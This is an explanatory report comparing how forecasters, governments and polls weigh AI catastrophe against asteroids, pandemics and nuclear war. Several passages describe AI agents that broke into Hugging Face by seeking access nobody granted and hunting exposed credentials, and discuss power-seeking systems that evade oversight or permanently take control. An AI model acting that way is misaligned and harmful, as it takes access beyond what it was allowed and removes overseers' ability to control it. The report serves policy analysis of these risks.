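However, it assumes the step that most needs evidence. RAND asked whether an AI could kill everyone, and the Observatory answers that it could if it already ruled the world permanently. The chance of extinction then depends on two other numbers:

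chance of extinction = chance of permanent loss of control × chance that the AI then kills everyone

The RAND study does not estimate the first number, and past genocides are no guide to it because they were carried out by people with armies. The second number depends mainly on the AI's motive. An AI with billions of years would have time to kill the last islanders, but it might have no reason to. Some of the tournament's forecasters had made the same point.

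The exchange also suggests that extinction is an awkward measure of the risk from AI. If an AI took permanent control and left people alive, Ord would count it as an existential catastrophe, but under the tournament's definitions it would be neither a catastrophe nor an extinction. The tournament's AI figures may therefore leave out some of the outcomes that worry people most.

### Craters, near misses and arguments

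A probability of one in a thousand looks the same in a table whether it comes from counting events or from guessing. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids by counting past impacts, and astronomers can also look for the next asteroid that might hit. An impact as large as the one that wiped out the dinosaurs happens about once in 100 million years, or about one chance in a million per century.

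Scientists can set an upper limit on the risk of extinction from all natural causes combined, including unknown ones, because humanity has survived them for at least 200,000 years. If the risk had been 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would have been less than one in a million. If it had been 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about one in ten. Another version of *Global catastrophic risk* explains that researchers are therefore confident that the yearly risk is below 1 in 14,000 and think it is probably below 1 in 87,000. One objection is that only survivors can make this calculation, so a species that had survived a high risk by luck would also conclude that the risk was low. The method also doesn't apply to new dangers.

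Estimating the risk from disease requires judgement, even with centuries of records to count from. Most of the tournament's teams calculated that a pathogen had killed more than 1% of humanity within five years about once every 300 years, which would imply a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. The superforecasters' median for natural pathogens was under 4%, lower by a factor of five or six, because they thought vaccines and antibiotics had made history a poor guide.

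Nuclear war has a short record with no catastrophe in it. Some forecasters applied the "rule of three", which says that if something has not happened in *n* years, its yearly chance is very probably below 3 ÷ *n*. With 77 years of nuclear weapons up to 2022:

3 ÷ 77 ≈ 3.9% a year, or about 95% by 2100

So the record rules out almost nothing. Near misses supply more evidence, but somebody has to guess how close each one came to war. If there had been ten false alarms as serious as the one in 1983, and each had a 1% chance of starting a war, the chance of at least one war would have been about 10%. If each had a 10% chance, it would have been 65%. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) found "an extraordinary level of uncertainty" in forecasts of nuclear escalation. It attributed this mainly to deep disagreements about how escalation works, including which paths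 it is most likely to take and how much the initial crisis shapes what follows. Estimates of the death toll then depend on models of nuclear winter that nobody has been able to test.

For AI there is neither a frequency nor an agreed list of near misses, though the break-ins of 2026 may start one. Forecasters rely on arguments instead. One of the most careful is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who in 2021 broke the danger up to 2070 into steps and gave each a probability, on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened:

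- People can build advanced AI that plans and acts: 65%
- They have strong incentives to use it: 80%
- Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive: 40%
- Some systems seek power in ways nobody intended and do over $1 trillion of damage: 65%
- This grows until humanity permanently loses power: 40%
- That counts as an existential catastrophe: 95%

The product of these probabilities is about 5%. Carlsmith's method lets critics say exactly which step they dispute, and it shows which events would count as evidence. For instance, the attack on Hugging Face bears on the fourth step because agents sought access that nobody had meant to give them, but the damage was far less than $1 trillion.

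Splitting the estimate into steps does not make it more reliable. Assigning 90% to every step gives 53%, assigning 30% gives less than 0.1%, and no record of past events could show either result to be wrong. Carlsmith had raised his own estimate to over 10% by May 2022.

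## How do governments weigh an uncertain AI risk against better-known ones?

Governments must decide each year how much to spend on flood defences, vaccines and now AI, even when forecasters disagree. Many keep an official list of dangers to help them choose, and they usually estimate how likely each danger is and how much harm it would do. This method works well for floods and fairly well for pandemics, but badly for AI, because officials have no past cases from which to estimate a frequency and no agreed description of the event.

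### Six hazards under one American law

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The U.S. Code now defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, which is narrower than Bostrom's definition. The Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of these risks. The Secretary must report to Congress within a year and then every ten years, an interval that is sensible for volcanoes but very long for AI.

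The Act's examples of catastrophic threats are pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and threats from "emerging technologies". The list does not name AI, but the Department of Homeland Security specified it when commissioning a study from a RAND research centre. The resulting *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* covers AI and the other five hazards.

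Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), who wrote the assessment, measured consequences in four categories:

- **Mortality:** deaths within a few years, in bands from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more".
- **Ecosystem instability:** damage to the natural systems that people depend on.
- **Societal instability:** disruption of economies and governments.
- **Reduced human capability:** loss of health, of ties to other people, or of control over one's own surroundings.

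They added the last three because an event that killed relatively few people could still stop civil society from functioning. The RAND scheme therefore covers an AI that takes power and leaves people alive, which the 2022 forecasting tournament did not. Such a takeover would count as a severe loss of human capability, though Willis and colleagues admit that this category is the hardest to define.

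They had far more to go on for some hazards than for others.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | About 3 km across: once in 10 million years. About 300 m: once in 100,000 years | Craters and telescopes |
| Supervolcano | Once in about 15,000 years | Clear but incomplete geological record |
| Climate change | Warming above 4°C: under 1% | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
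| Pandemic | No single figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for engineered ones |
| Nuclear war | From negligible to over 80% this century | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

Willis and colleagues decided not to rank the risks in the assessment by multiplying each one's likelihood by its consequence. They would have had little confidence in any probability for the newer risks, and they thought that comparing such different processes by probability would "submerge more information than it would reveal".

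Governments can compare AI risk with better-known hazards by asking the same questions about each: how it could unfold, what it would do, and where people could step in. For example, solar storms can disable power grids. A country could prevent the danger by using less electricity, interrupt it by shielding equipment, limit its effects by keeping spare transformers, and prepare to recover by storing enough food to last until repairs are finished. Officials can compare hazards this way without knowing the odds of any of them, but the comparison doesn't show them how to divide a budget.

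### Why AI fits the method worst

An AI system does harm only through something else, such as a weapon, a laboratory, a market or a person who believes it, whereas an asteroid or a virus does harm directly. Willis and colleagues therefore describe AI mainly as a risk multiplier that makes nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage more likely or more severe. Their chart of hazards shows AI's effects on existing risks separately from "unaligned" artificial general intelligence.

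RAND uses the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where people do not know or cannot agree on how a system works, how probable its outcomes are, or how to value those outcomes. People disagree about all three for AI, while specialists on nuclear war disagree mostly about probability, since the direct effects of a warhead are well understood.

Unlike an asteroid, AI also brings benefits, so a government has to consider its net risk, meaning the risk that remains after allowing for those benefits and any precautions. AI might help to design vaccines or track asteroids, so a rule that slowed its development could raise some of the other risks.

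RAND's four kinds of intervention work less well for AI too. In its assessment, RAND suggests safer design, human oversight, monitoring and the ability to withdraw a faulty system. It offers no measures for limiting the damage once a catastrophe has begun, and it calls recovery "not applicable" because nobody knows what people would be recovering from.

Willis and colleagues called the likelihood of an AI takeover over a century unknowable, but found "no compelling evidence" that one could happen in the next 30 years. Their footnote cites an item on AI consciousness and the "mirage" paper by Schaeffer and colleagues. This is thin support, because the "mirage" paper has little bearing on what AI will be able to do in 2054. A lack of evidence also doesn't show that a takeover is impossible, especially since the assessment found little evidence of any kind in this field. The finding is better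 read as a fair description of what was known in 2024 than as a forecast.

### Britain's two lists

The British government keeps one list for emergencies and another for slow-moving problems. The emergency list, the *National Risk Register 2026*, is the public version of an internal security assessment. Ministers published it on 14 July 2026, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its network.

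The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how officials score 95 risks and scenarios for likelihood and impact, each from 1 to 5. They estimate the chance of an accident or natural hazard over five years, but use two years for malicious acts because those threats change faster. For each risk they describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, they assume that up to half the population falls ill, put the chance at 5–25%, and rate the impact as catastrophic. They give a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve Britain or its allies a 1–5% chance and rate its impact one grade lower.

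This is a practical way to plan for power cuts, but it suits extreme AI risks poorly. A reasonable worst case leaves out extremes such as extinction. The lowest band of likelihood also covers everything below 0.2%, so a one-in-a-thousand danger gets the same likelihood score as a one-in-a-billion danger.

The choice of two years or five could also matter. In the 2022 tournament, AI specialists gave a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. Spread evenly over the years, that is slightly more than 0.2% in five years and about 0.09% in two. A rogue AI would therefore fall in the lowest band if officials treated it as malicious, using the two-year period, and in the next band up if they treated it as an accident, using the five-year period. The register's method has no obvious category for a system that attacks people without being told to.

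According to Defence Online (2026), the government added seven risks to the register this year. The additions the guide describes include a cyber attack on water infrastructure, two kinds of disruption to data infrastructure, a "digital resilience failure" like the global computer outage of July 2024, and interference in democracy. Loss of control of AI is not among them. The guide does say AI can help human attackers by automating cyber attacks and letting less skilled people carry them out.

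The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) lists AI among 26 long-term problems, alongside others such as climate change, antimicrobial resistance, plant pests and skills shortages. Officials used scenarios and maps of how one risk feeds another because, the government explains, probability scores work less well for continuous problems that affect whole systems. Departments that write entries for the separate emergency register must now show how chronic risks, including AI, make each emergency worse.

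That arrangement suits a gradual loss of control better than a sudden one, which needs someone on call. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, did most of their damage within days.

Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in February an MP asked whether the next risk register would include AI loss of control. Dan Jarvis, the Cabinet Office minister, replied that officials keep every risk under review and that the existing register already treated AI as a chronic risk. According to a longer copy of the answer on Parallel Parliament, he also pointed to a separate AI risk register at the science department. So loss of control may well be covered in documents that the public cannot see.

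In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, spoke publicly of future risks from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control", according to the House of Lords Library. He added that he was not forecasting Hollywood film scenarios. In March 2026 a science minister told Parliament, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that many experts take this possibility seriously. Neither McCallum nor the minister gave a probability.

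### Rankings, a clock and a scientific review

Each year the World Economic Forum, which runs the Davos meeting of political and business leaders, asks more than a thousand experts to rate the severity of about 30 global risks. Its *Global Risks Report 2026* ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th for the next two years and fifth for the next ten, the largest rise of any risk between the two rankings. Geoeconomic confrontation, which means using tariffs, sanctions and similar measures to put pressure on other countries, ranked first for the next two years, and extreme weather ranked first for the next ten.

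The change of 25 places resembles the view of the forecasters who thought nuclear weapons were the greater danger before 2030 and AI the greater danger later. But the Forum's category is very broad, so a respondent who expected AI to put people out of work could rate it as highly as one who expected a machine takeover. The experts also answered in 2025, before the break-ins of 2026, so a survey this autumn might well place AI higher on the two-year list.

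The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reduces every danger to one number. In January 2026 its experts set the Doomsday Clock, a symbol of how close humanity is to destroying itself, at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest since the clock began in 1947. They cited nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and AI. AI concerned them mainly because it could worsen other dangers through military use, help with designing pathogens, and disinformation. The clock is useful for getting attention, but it is of almost no use for dividing a budget among these risks because no formula connects the seconds to a probability. Readers also cannot work out how many of the 85 seconds AI accounts for, or what would have to happen for the experts to move the hand back.

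The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest thing to a shared scientific assessment of AI. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* reports that more than 30 countries supported it, and lists deepfakes, biological weapons and cyber attacks as the growing concerns. On loss of control, the scientists concluded that current systems lacked the necessary abilities, that some of those abilities were improving, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely it was. They gave no probability. They described the choice governments face as an "evidence dilemma", because a government that acts early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, but may find it is too late if it waits for proof.

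### Dividing loss of control into grades

"Loss of control" can mean anything from an AI agent deleting a folder to the end of human government. Nobody can plan for that whole range at once, so several groups have divided it into levels of severity.

Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deception, proposed three grades in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). They sort cases by how severe the harm is and how long it persists:

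- **Deviation:** a system departs from what people wanted, but the harm is limited.
- **Bounded loss of control:** the harm is severe, but people can still contain it, perhaps with great difficulty.
- **Strict loss of control:** the harm is severe and people can no longer bring it to an end.

On this three-level scale, the attack on Hugging Face looks like a deviation, since the damage was modest and OpenAI could stop the agents once it noticed them. The botnet that Dario Amodei feared would be a bounded loss if engineers eventually removed it. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, uses five levels.

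Dividing loss of control into grades makes the risk easier to assess because there is evidence about the lowest grade, deviations. Officials can count deviations, work out what stopped each one, and ask what would have happened if that safeguard had failed. It is harder to use this evidence to estimate the risk of the highest grade, strict loss of control. Small earthquakes help predict large ones because seismologists know roughly how the number of earthquakes falls as their size increases. Nobody has shown that deviations and strict losses of control follow a similar rule, and a hundred contained incidents might mean that control is fragile or that it works.

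In the meantime, Stix and her colleagues advise governments and companies to limit where an AI system works, which tools it can use and what it has permission to do. Operators can set all these limits today, without first finding out whether the system has dangerous aims.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation founded by veterans of the atomic bomb project, applies a similar idea through a formula that American security planners long used for terrorism:

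risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 10% chance in a given year that AI agents try to break into a hospital network (the threat), a 20% chance that an attempt succeeds (the vulnerability), and a loss of $50 million if it does (the consequence). The expected loss is $1 million a year. If better passwords cut the vulnerability to 10%, the expected loss falls to $500,000. The passwords would halve the expected loss whether the threat was 1% or 50%, so the hospital can work out the proportional benefit without knowing how likely an attempt is. It still needs a rough estimate of the threat to decide whether the passwords are worth their price.

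The formula treats threat and vulnerability as independent, but often they are not. Terrorists look for weak targets, and the agents of July 2026 searched the internet for exposed credentials. If one hospital improves its passwords, an intruder may move on to another hospital, in which case total risk falls by less than the formula suggests.

RAND had earlier called recovery "not applicable", but its July 2025 paper, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), argued that governments should have emergency protocols ready. Such protocols can be useful even if nobody can describe the catastrophe in advance, because officials can still decide who receives the alert, who may order a data centre to shut down, and how hospitals would manage without their networks. The British government prepares for many emergencies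 in the same way, by planning for consequences they have in common, such as a loss of essential services.

### Two programmes and one budget

Suppose a government has $100 million to spend over ten years and can afford only one of two programmes. All the figures here are invented.

The first programme would build flood defences. Records show a 2% chance each year of a flood that kills 5,000 people, which is 100 expected deaths a year. The defences would prevent 20% of them:

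100 × 20% = 20 lives saved a year

The second would pay for monitoring and emergency shutdown of AI systems. It would cut the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people by 5%. Advisers disagree by a factor of ten about how likely the catastrophe is.

| Yearly chance of an AI catastrophe | Expected deaths a year | Lives the AI programme saves a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
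| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 5 | Flood defences |
| 1 in 25,000 | 400 | 20 | Equal |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | AI programme |

The AI programme is the better choice if the risk is above 1 in 25,000, and the advisers' estimates fall on either side of that figure. An official who cannot tell which adviser is right can weight the two estimates. With equal weights, the AI programme saves 27.5 lives a year on average, more than the flood defences. The two options save the same number of lives on average when the higher estimate gets one-third of the weight.

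The way officials combine the advisers' opinions can also reverse the decision. Studies of expert opinion often use a geometric mean, which here gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000. The AI programme would then save about 16 lives a year and lose to the alternative. For a choice based on expected lives saved, the ordinary weighted average is the right method because it preserves the possibility that the more worried adviser is correct.

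A programme's cost-effectiveness depends on how much it would reduce a risk as well as on the size of that risk. If the AI programme would cut the risk by 1% instead of 5%, it would save between one and ten lives a year, and the flood defences would be better value on either estimate. If it would cut the risk by 25%, it would save at least 25 lives a year and be better value than the flood defences on either estimate. Engineers know from long experience what a flood wall does, but nobody has comparable experience of preventing AI catastrophes, so the 5% figure may be at least as uncertain as the probability of a catastrophe.

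Governments usually build the most useful defences first, so further spending on the same risk tends to achieve less. If the country already has good flood walls, another $100 million might prevent only 4% of the deaths, or four a year, and the AI programme would be better even on the lower estimate. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament seem to have reasoned this way when they gave AI the largest share of extra money. The argument applies only while there is useful work left to fund, and a new field with few trained people may be unable to spend a sudden increase well.

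**The value of further evidence.** Before choosing, the government could pay for research into which adviser is right. Suppose each is equally likely to be. Without research it would pick the AI programme and save 27.5 lives a year on average. A perfect study would let it save 50 if the higher estimate is true, and switch to flood defences and save 20 if the lower one is true:

(50 + 20) ÷ 2 = 35 lives a year

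The study would therefore save an expected 7.5 lives a year, or 75 over the ten years. The flood programme saves one life for every $500,000, so the government should pay up to $37.5 million for the study.

Real research is rarely so conclusive. If the study identified the right adviser only 70% of the time, the average would rise from 27.5 to 28.25 lives a year, and the study would be worth about $3.75 million. It would be worth nothing if every possible result led to the same choice, as would happen if the AI programme cut the risk by only 1%. A 2017 paper by Anthony Barrett uses this approach to judge how much research on global catastrophes is worth, according to an abstract on the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Risk & Decision Analysis* page. Because a better estimate of the danger doesn't protect anyone by itself, the AI studies most worth funding may be those that test whether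 a safeguard works.

The example assumes that a life counts equally in both cases and that the government wants to save as many lives as it can on average. Voters may prefer a flood wall because they can see it. A government might also choose the AI programme to guard against the worst outcome, even if it expected to save fewer lives.

### Counting the same deaths twice

Treating AI as a risk multiplier makes it easy to count the same deaths twice. Suppose a health ministry expects engineered diseases to kill 1,000 people a year on average, including 400 who would die only because AI had helped an attacker. A technology ministry expects AI to kill 500 people a year, counting the same 400 deaths and another 100 from rogue AI.

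- Adding the two totals: 1,000 + 500 = 1,500 deaths
- Counting each death once: 1,000 + 100 = 1,100 deaths

Both ministries' figures are correct, but a finance minister who adds them overstates the danger by more than a third. RAND avoids this mistake because it never adds its six hazards together. Doing so could count some of the same risk twice, since its chapter on AI discusses nuclear war and pandemics, which also have their own chapters. Willis and colleagues also judge that AI is about as likely as people to cause a global environmental catastrophe. Those two probabilities can't simply be added, because AI would cause much of that damage by carrying out human decisions.

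The British approach is tidier. Officials count AI's effect on a cyber attack or an epidemic under the entry for that emergency, and describe AI separately without a score. This gives no total for the harm from AI, so an official who wants to know how much AI adds to national risk must search through dozens of entries. The World Economic Forum, by contrast, ranks AI, cyber insecurity and disinformation separately, so the same fear of AI-made propaganda can raise two entries in the ranking.

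Benefits can also be counted twice. If a vaccine programme would prevent half of the 400 AI-assisted deaths, and controls on AI models would also prevent half, the two together would prevent 300, assuming they work independently. The vaccines would prevent 200 deaths, and the controls would prevent half of the remaining 200. But each ministry could honestly claim 200 in its own budget request, which would add up to 400.

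A cleaner way to measure AI's contribution is to compare total deaths from all causes with what the total would be without AI. In the example, the difference is 500 deaths. If AI also helped doctors prevent 150 deaths from disease, the net figure would be 350. The arithmetic is simple, but it requires an estimate of what a world without AI would look like, which becomes harder to make every year as more people rely on AI.

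### The objection to tiny probabilities

The allocation example used chances as small as 1 in 100,000 a year. Some critics think governments should not reason this way, because a large enough disaster can make any chance, however small, seem to demand action. Bostrom himself satirized the problem in 2009. In his story, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises an immense reward in return. Pascal doubts him, but the mugger keeps raising the reward until even a minuscule chance that he is honest makes it rational to hand over the wallet. An official who follows expected values without limit could likewise be persuaded to spend a budget on a very unlikely threat if the claimed harm were large enough.

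Counting future generations makes the disaster larger still. Willis and colleagues quote the political scientist Joseph Nye, who objected that this leads to a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". They also discuss moral theories that put more weight on likely harms to people alive today, especially vulnerable people. They try to keep their own framework acceptable to both sides by looking for measures that help with both ordinary and extreme disasters.

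Defenders of spending on AI safety can rightly answer part of this by pointing out that the published chances of an AI catastrophe are not tiny. Even the superforecasters, the sceptics in the 2022 tournament, put the chance at about 2% by 2100. Governments already act on much smaller risks. The chance of an asteroid three kilometres across hitting the Earth in a given century is roughly 1 in 100,000, and few people object to paying astronomers to look for them.

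The case also doesn't depend on counting future generations, since the example above counted only the 10 million people the catastrophe would kill. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that the ordinary cost-benefit analysis governments use for road safety justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now. Ignoring every chance below some cutoff creates problems, because any large risk can be divided into many small ones. If an analyst lists a hundred equally likely ways a disaster could happen, a 1 in 1,000 chance becomes a hundred chances of 1 in 100,000, each of which may fall below the cutoff.

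Estimates of AI risk rest on weaker evidence than estimates of asteroid risk, because astronomers can check the asteroid figure and nobody can yet check the figures for AI. Critics can reasonably argue that officials should give less weight to a 2% chance with no firm evidence behind it than to a 2% chance of a flood. But that doesn't justify treating the AI risk as zero, which would also be a guess, and a more confident one than most sceptics have made.

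RAND recommends that governments fund research to reduce the uncertainty, and that they develop plans for a hazard when the evidence is adequate. The evidence on asteroids already allows a good deal of planning, but waiting for adequate evidence on AI could take a long time, and the harm may come first. Governments could begin with measures that would be worth their cost even if the lower estimate of the risk is right. A company that isolates its test systems and monitors its AI agents is also better protected against human hackers, and a hospital that can work without its network will cope better with a power cut.

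## Where does the public rank AI among possible catastrophes?

How high the public ranks AI among possible catastrophes depends heavily on the question. Most people say AI worries them when pollsters ask about it alone, but most leave it out when asked to pick the most likely causes of human extinction.

### Surveys that compare risks

RAND's *U.S. Adults’ Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards* covers public views of the six hazards, including AI, that RAND assessed for the American government. Most other surveys comparing AI with such dangers cover only extinction.

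Few people mention AI unprompted. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 British adults online to write down three things they thought "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". It sorted the answers with a language model and checked the sorting by hand. It estimates that 9% of British adults would name AI.

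The polling company YouGov instead gives people a list, ranging from nuclear war to a zombie apocalypse, and asks which items, if any, they think are "the most likely to cause human extinction". They can choose up to three. The table compares the British answers given without a list with YouGov's results for Britain in 2023 and for 1,128 American citizens on 14–16 August 2025.

| Cause of extinction | Britain 2024, no list | Britain 2023, from a list | United States 2025, from a list |
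|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% | 34% |
| Nuclear war | 42% | 55% | 55% |
| Pandemic | 37% | 29% | 26% |
| Asteroid or similar | 25% | 20% | 22% |
| AI | 9% | 17% | 16% |

The nuclear figure in the first column includes other weapons of mass destruction. Adding people who wrote only "war" would raise it to 75%. AI comes last of the five in every column, though in the American poll it was level with volcanoes and tsunamis (15%) and ahead of bees dying out (11%).

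AI has risen in these rankings. In YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023), the share of Britons who chose AI was 5% in 2016, 7% in early 2022 and 17% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI. No other cause rose between the last two surveys.

News can change the answers quickly. In January 2022, 43% of the 1,747 British adults surveyed by YouGov (2022) chose nuclear war. After Russia invaded Ukraine, YouGov found that 61% did, while the shares choosing other causes barely changed. The figure fell to 55% by 2023, but the campaign group London CND's *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction* reports that two-thirds chose nuclear war in January 2025.

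Pollsters do not seem to have repeated such a comparison since the agent attacks of July 2026 became public. The closest survey is Chapman University's annual Survey of American Fears, which came out in October. But according to Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, the survey's 1,221 respondents answered between 7 and 21 April, which was before the attacks became public.

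Chapman asks people how afraid they are of each item separately, so they don't have to choose between them. This year, AI harming the political process ranked third, with 51.9% afraid or very afraid of it, and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, with 49.7%. Corrupt government officials ranked first, with 61.1%, and a new world war second, with 58%. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that both fears of AI ranked above climate change and cyberterrorism.

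The exact ranks mean little. According to Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear*, the margin of error is nearly four percentage points, so any of the fears ranked third to tenth could really be third. Chapman had also not asked about AI before, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. The two leading fears, propaganda and unemployment, are not about rogue AI, since both can happen without a system disobeying anyone.

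### The polls of autumn 2026

Several organisations polled Americans about AI alone in September and October, after the agent incidents and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Three asked about human survival or extinction.

| Poll | Sample and dates | Question | Strongest answers | With milder answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for *Politico* | 2,064 adults, 13–15 September | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 37% "almost certain" or "significant" | 63% at least moderate |
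| Quinnipiac University | 1,202 adults, 24–27 September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned | 73% at least somewhat concerned |
| ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos | 2,545 adults, 9–13 October | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high risk | – |

The *Politico* figures come from The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and the others from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Headlines usually gave the larger totals, 63% and 73%, which include people who chose "moderate" or "somewhat". The share of adults who took the danger very seriously varied less, from 33% to 38% across the three polls, although the wording differed. This range is probably the best short summary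 of American opinion in these months.

Fewer people in the ABC poll saw a high risk of AI causing human extinction than of four other harms: hacking secure computer systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%), leaving people unable to make decisions without it (62%), and increasing economic inequality (54%). The hacking question did not distinguish between a rogue AI agent and a criminal using an AI tool, so we can't tell which people had in mind.

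When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. By that measure, the public thinks misuse is the greater danger, but the question doesn't show how many people worry about both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Many of those people presumably chose misuse when Quinnipiac made them pick one.

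A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, asked mainly about companies. It found that 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Quinnipiac's figure for concern about human survival was also 73%, but "serious harm to society" could mean unemployment or fraud, so neither result confirms the other.

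People also distrust those who give the warnings. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the *Politico* poll, though, about half thought that leaders who say AI could kill humanity believe it, while 26% thought they say so to make their products look more powerful. Apparently a fair number of Americans think these leaders are sincere but still don't trust them.

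### Why the two kinds of question disagree

Consider two of these results together:

- YouGov, August 2025: 16% of Americans chose AI as one of the likeliest causes of human extinction.
- Quinnipiac, September 2026: 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

The format of the question must account for much of the gap between the polls, because a similar gap appears within a single survey. In 2023, YouGov found that 17% of Britons chose AI as a likely cause of extinction, while 64% wanted the government to make contingency plans for threats from AI. Some of the gap between the polls may also be a real change of opinion, since they were taken thirteen eventful months apart.

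When a poll lets people choose only three dangers, they have to leave out the fourth, however much it worries them. Suppose everyone in a town believes that nuclear war has a 20% chance of ending humanity, climate change 15%, a pandemic 10% and AI 8%. If a pollster asked for the top three, nobody would choose AI, but the same people, with the same beliefs, may all say yes when asked whether AI poses at least a moderate risk.

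Limiting people to three choices can change which party looks more worried about AI. In YouGov's American poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI, while in the ABC poll 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction from AI. Party opinion may have shifted between the polls, since President Trump has dismissed the warnings, and YouGov's six-point gap is small for samples of a few hundred. But Democrats in the YouGov poll also had fewer choices left for AI, because 56% of them had used one of their three on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. Rethink Priorities suggested the same explanation for Britain, where voters for the right-wing party Reform UK were the most likely to name AI and much less likely than others to name climate change.

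**Prompting.** A list reminds people of dangers they would not have thought of. AI got 9% in Britain without a list and 17% with one, and the effect is larger than those figures suggest. Almost everyone who wrote their own answers gave three, while YouGov's respondents chose about two on average. As a share of all the answers given, AI therefore received:

- without a list: 9 ÷ 300 = 3%
- with a list: 17 ÷ 200 = 8.5%

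Rethink Priorities offers two possible reasons why people choose AI from a list of extinction causes more often than they name it unprompted. They may not think of AI on their own but find the idea plausible once they see it. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, and seeing it on a list may reassure them that the answer is respectable. The two surveys were a year apart and used different samples, so prompting may not explain the whole difference.

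A question about AI alone prompts people even more strongly to express concern, because it names no other threat and because agreeing with a statement is easier than choosing from a list. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed in July 2023 with the Center for AI Safety's statement, which places AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it in 2024.

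**Concern and probability.** How much a catastrophe concerns people can differ from how likely they think it is, so pollsters can't treat answers about concern as estimates of probability. In 2023 YouGov had Americans rate nine possible causes of extinction one at a time. AI concerned slightly more people than an act of God (42%) and fewer than climate change (52%). Yet 62% thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, which put it third of the nine for likelihood. Perhaps many believers expect divine judgement but do not fear it.

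Asking people directly for a probability does not give a clear answer either. In earlier work by Rethink Priorities, Americans' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was about 15%, but the most common single answer was about 1%. Answers also change with the format of the question, as the forecasting tournament's organisers found when they asked the public for odds instead of percentages.

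Specialists' answers also depend on how the question is asked. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated the severity of AI risks in their own fields and then chose their top three concerns from all 24 risks. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth among the top concerns but only 20th for severity. Even the most popular choice, weapons and cyber attacks, was a top-three concern for only 26.8% of the experts.

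A ranking is useful to a charity or ministry that wants to know which danger people think of first, while a question about a single risk shows whether a government would meet much resistance if it acted on that risk. Neither format measures how likely the public thinks a catastrophe is.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

The death toll explains only part of why a hazard frightens people. From the 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues had people rate dozens of activities and technologies for risk, and also for characteristics such as how new each one was and whether people could control their own exposure to it. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, and Slovic reduced them to two main factors:

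- **Dread risk** is high for hazards that people find frightening, uncontrollable, fatal and potentially catastrophic, especially if some people bear the risk while others get the benefit.
- **Unknown risk** is high for hazards that are new, poorly understood by science, hard for the people exposed to notice, and slow to do their damage.

He then plotted the hazards on a chart, which *Mapping acceptance* (2024) calls a "cognitive map", with one factor on each axis. Nuclear power fell in the corner where both factors are high. Bicycles were near the opposite corner because they are familiar and kill people one at a time.

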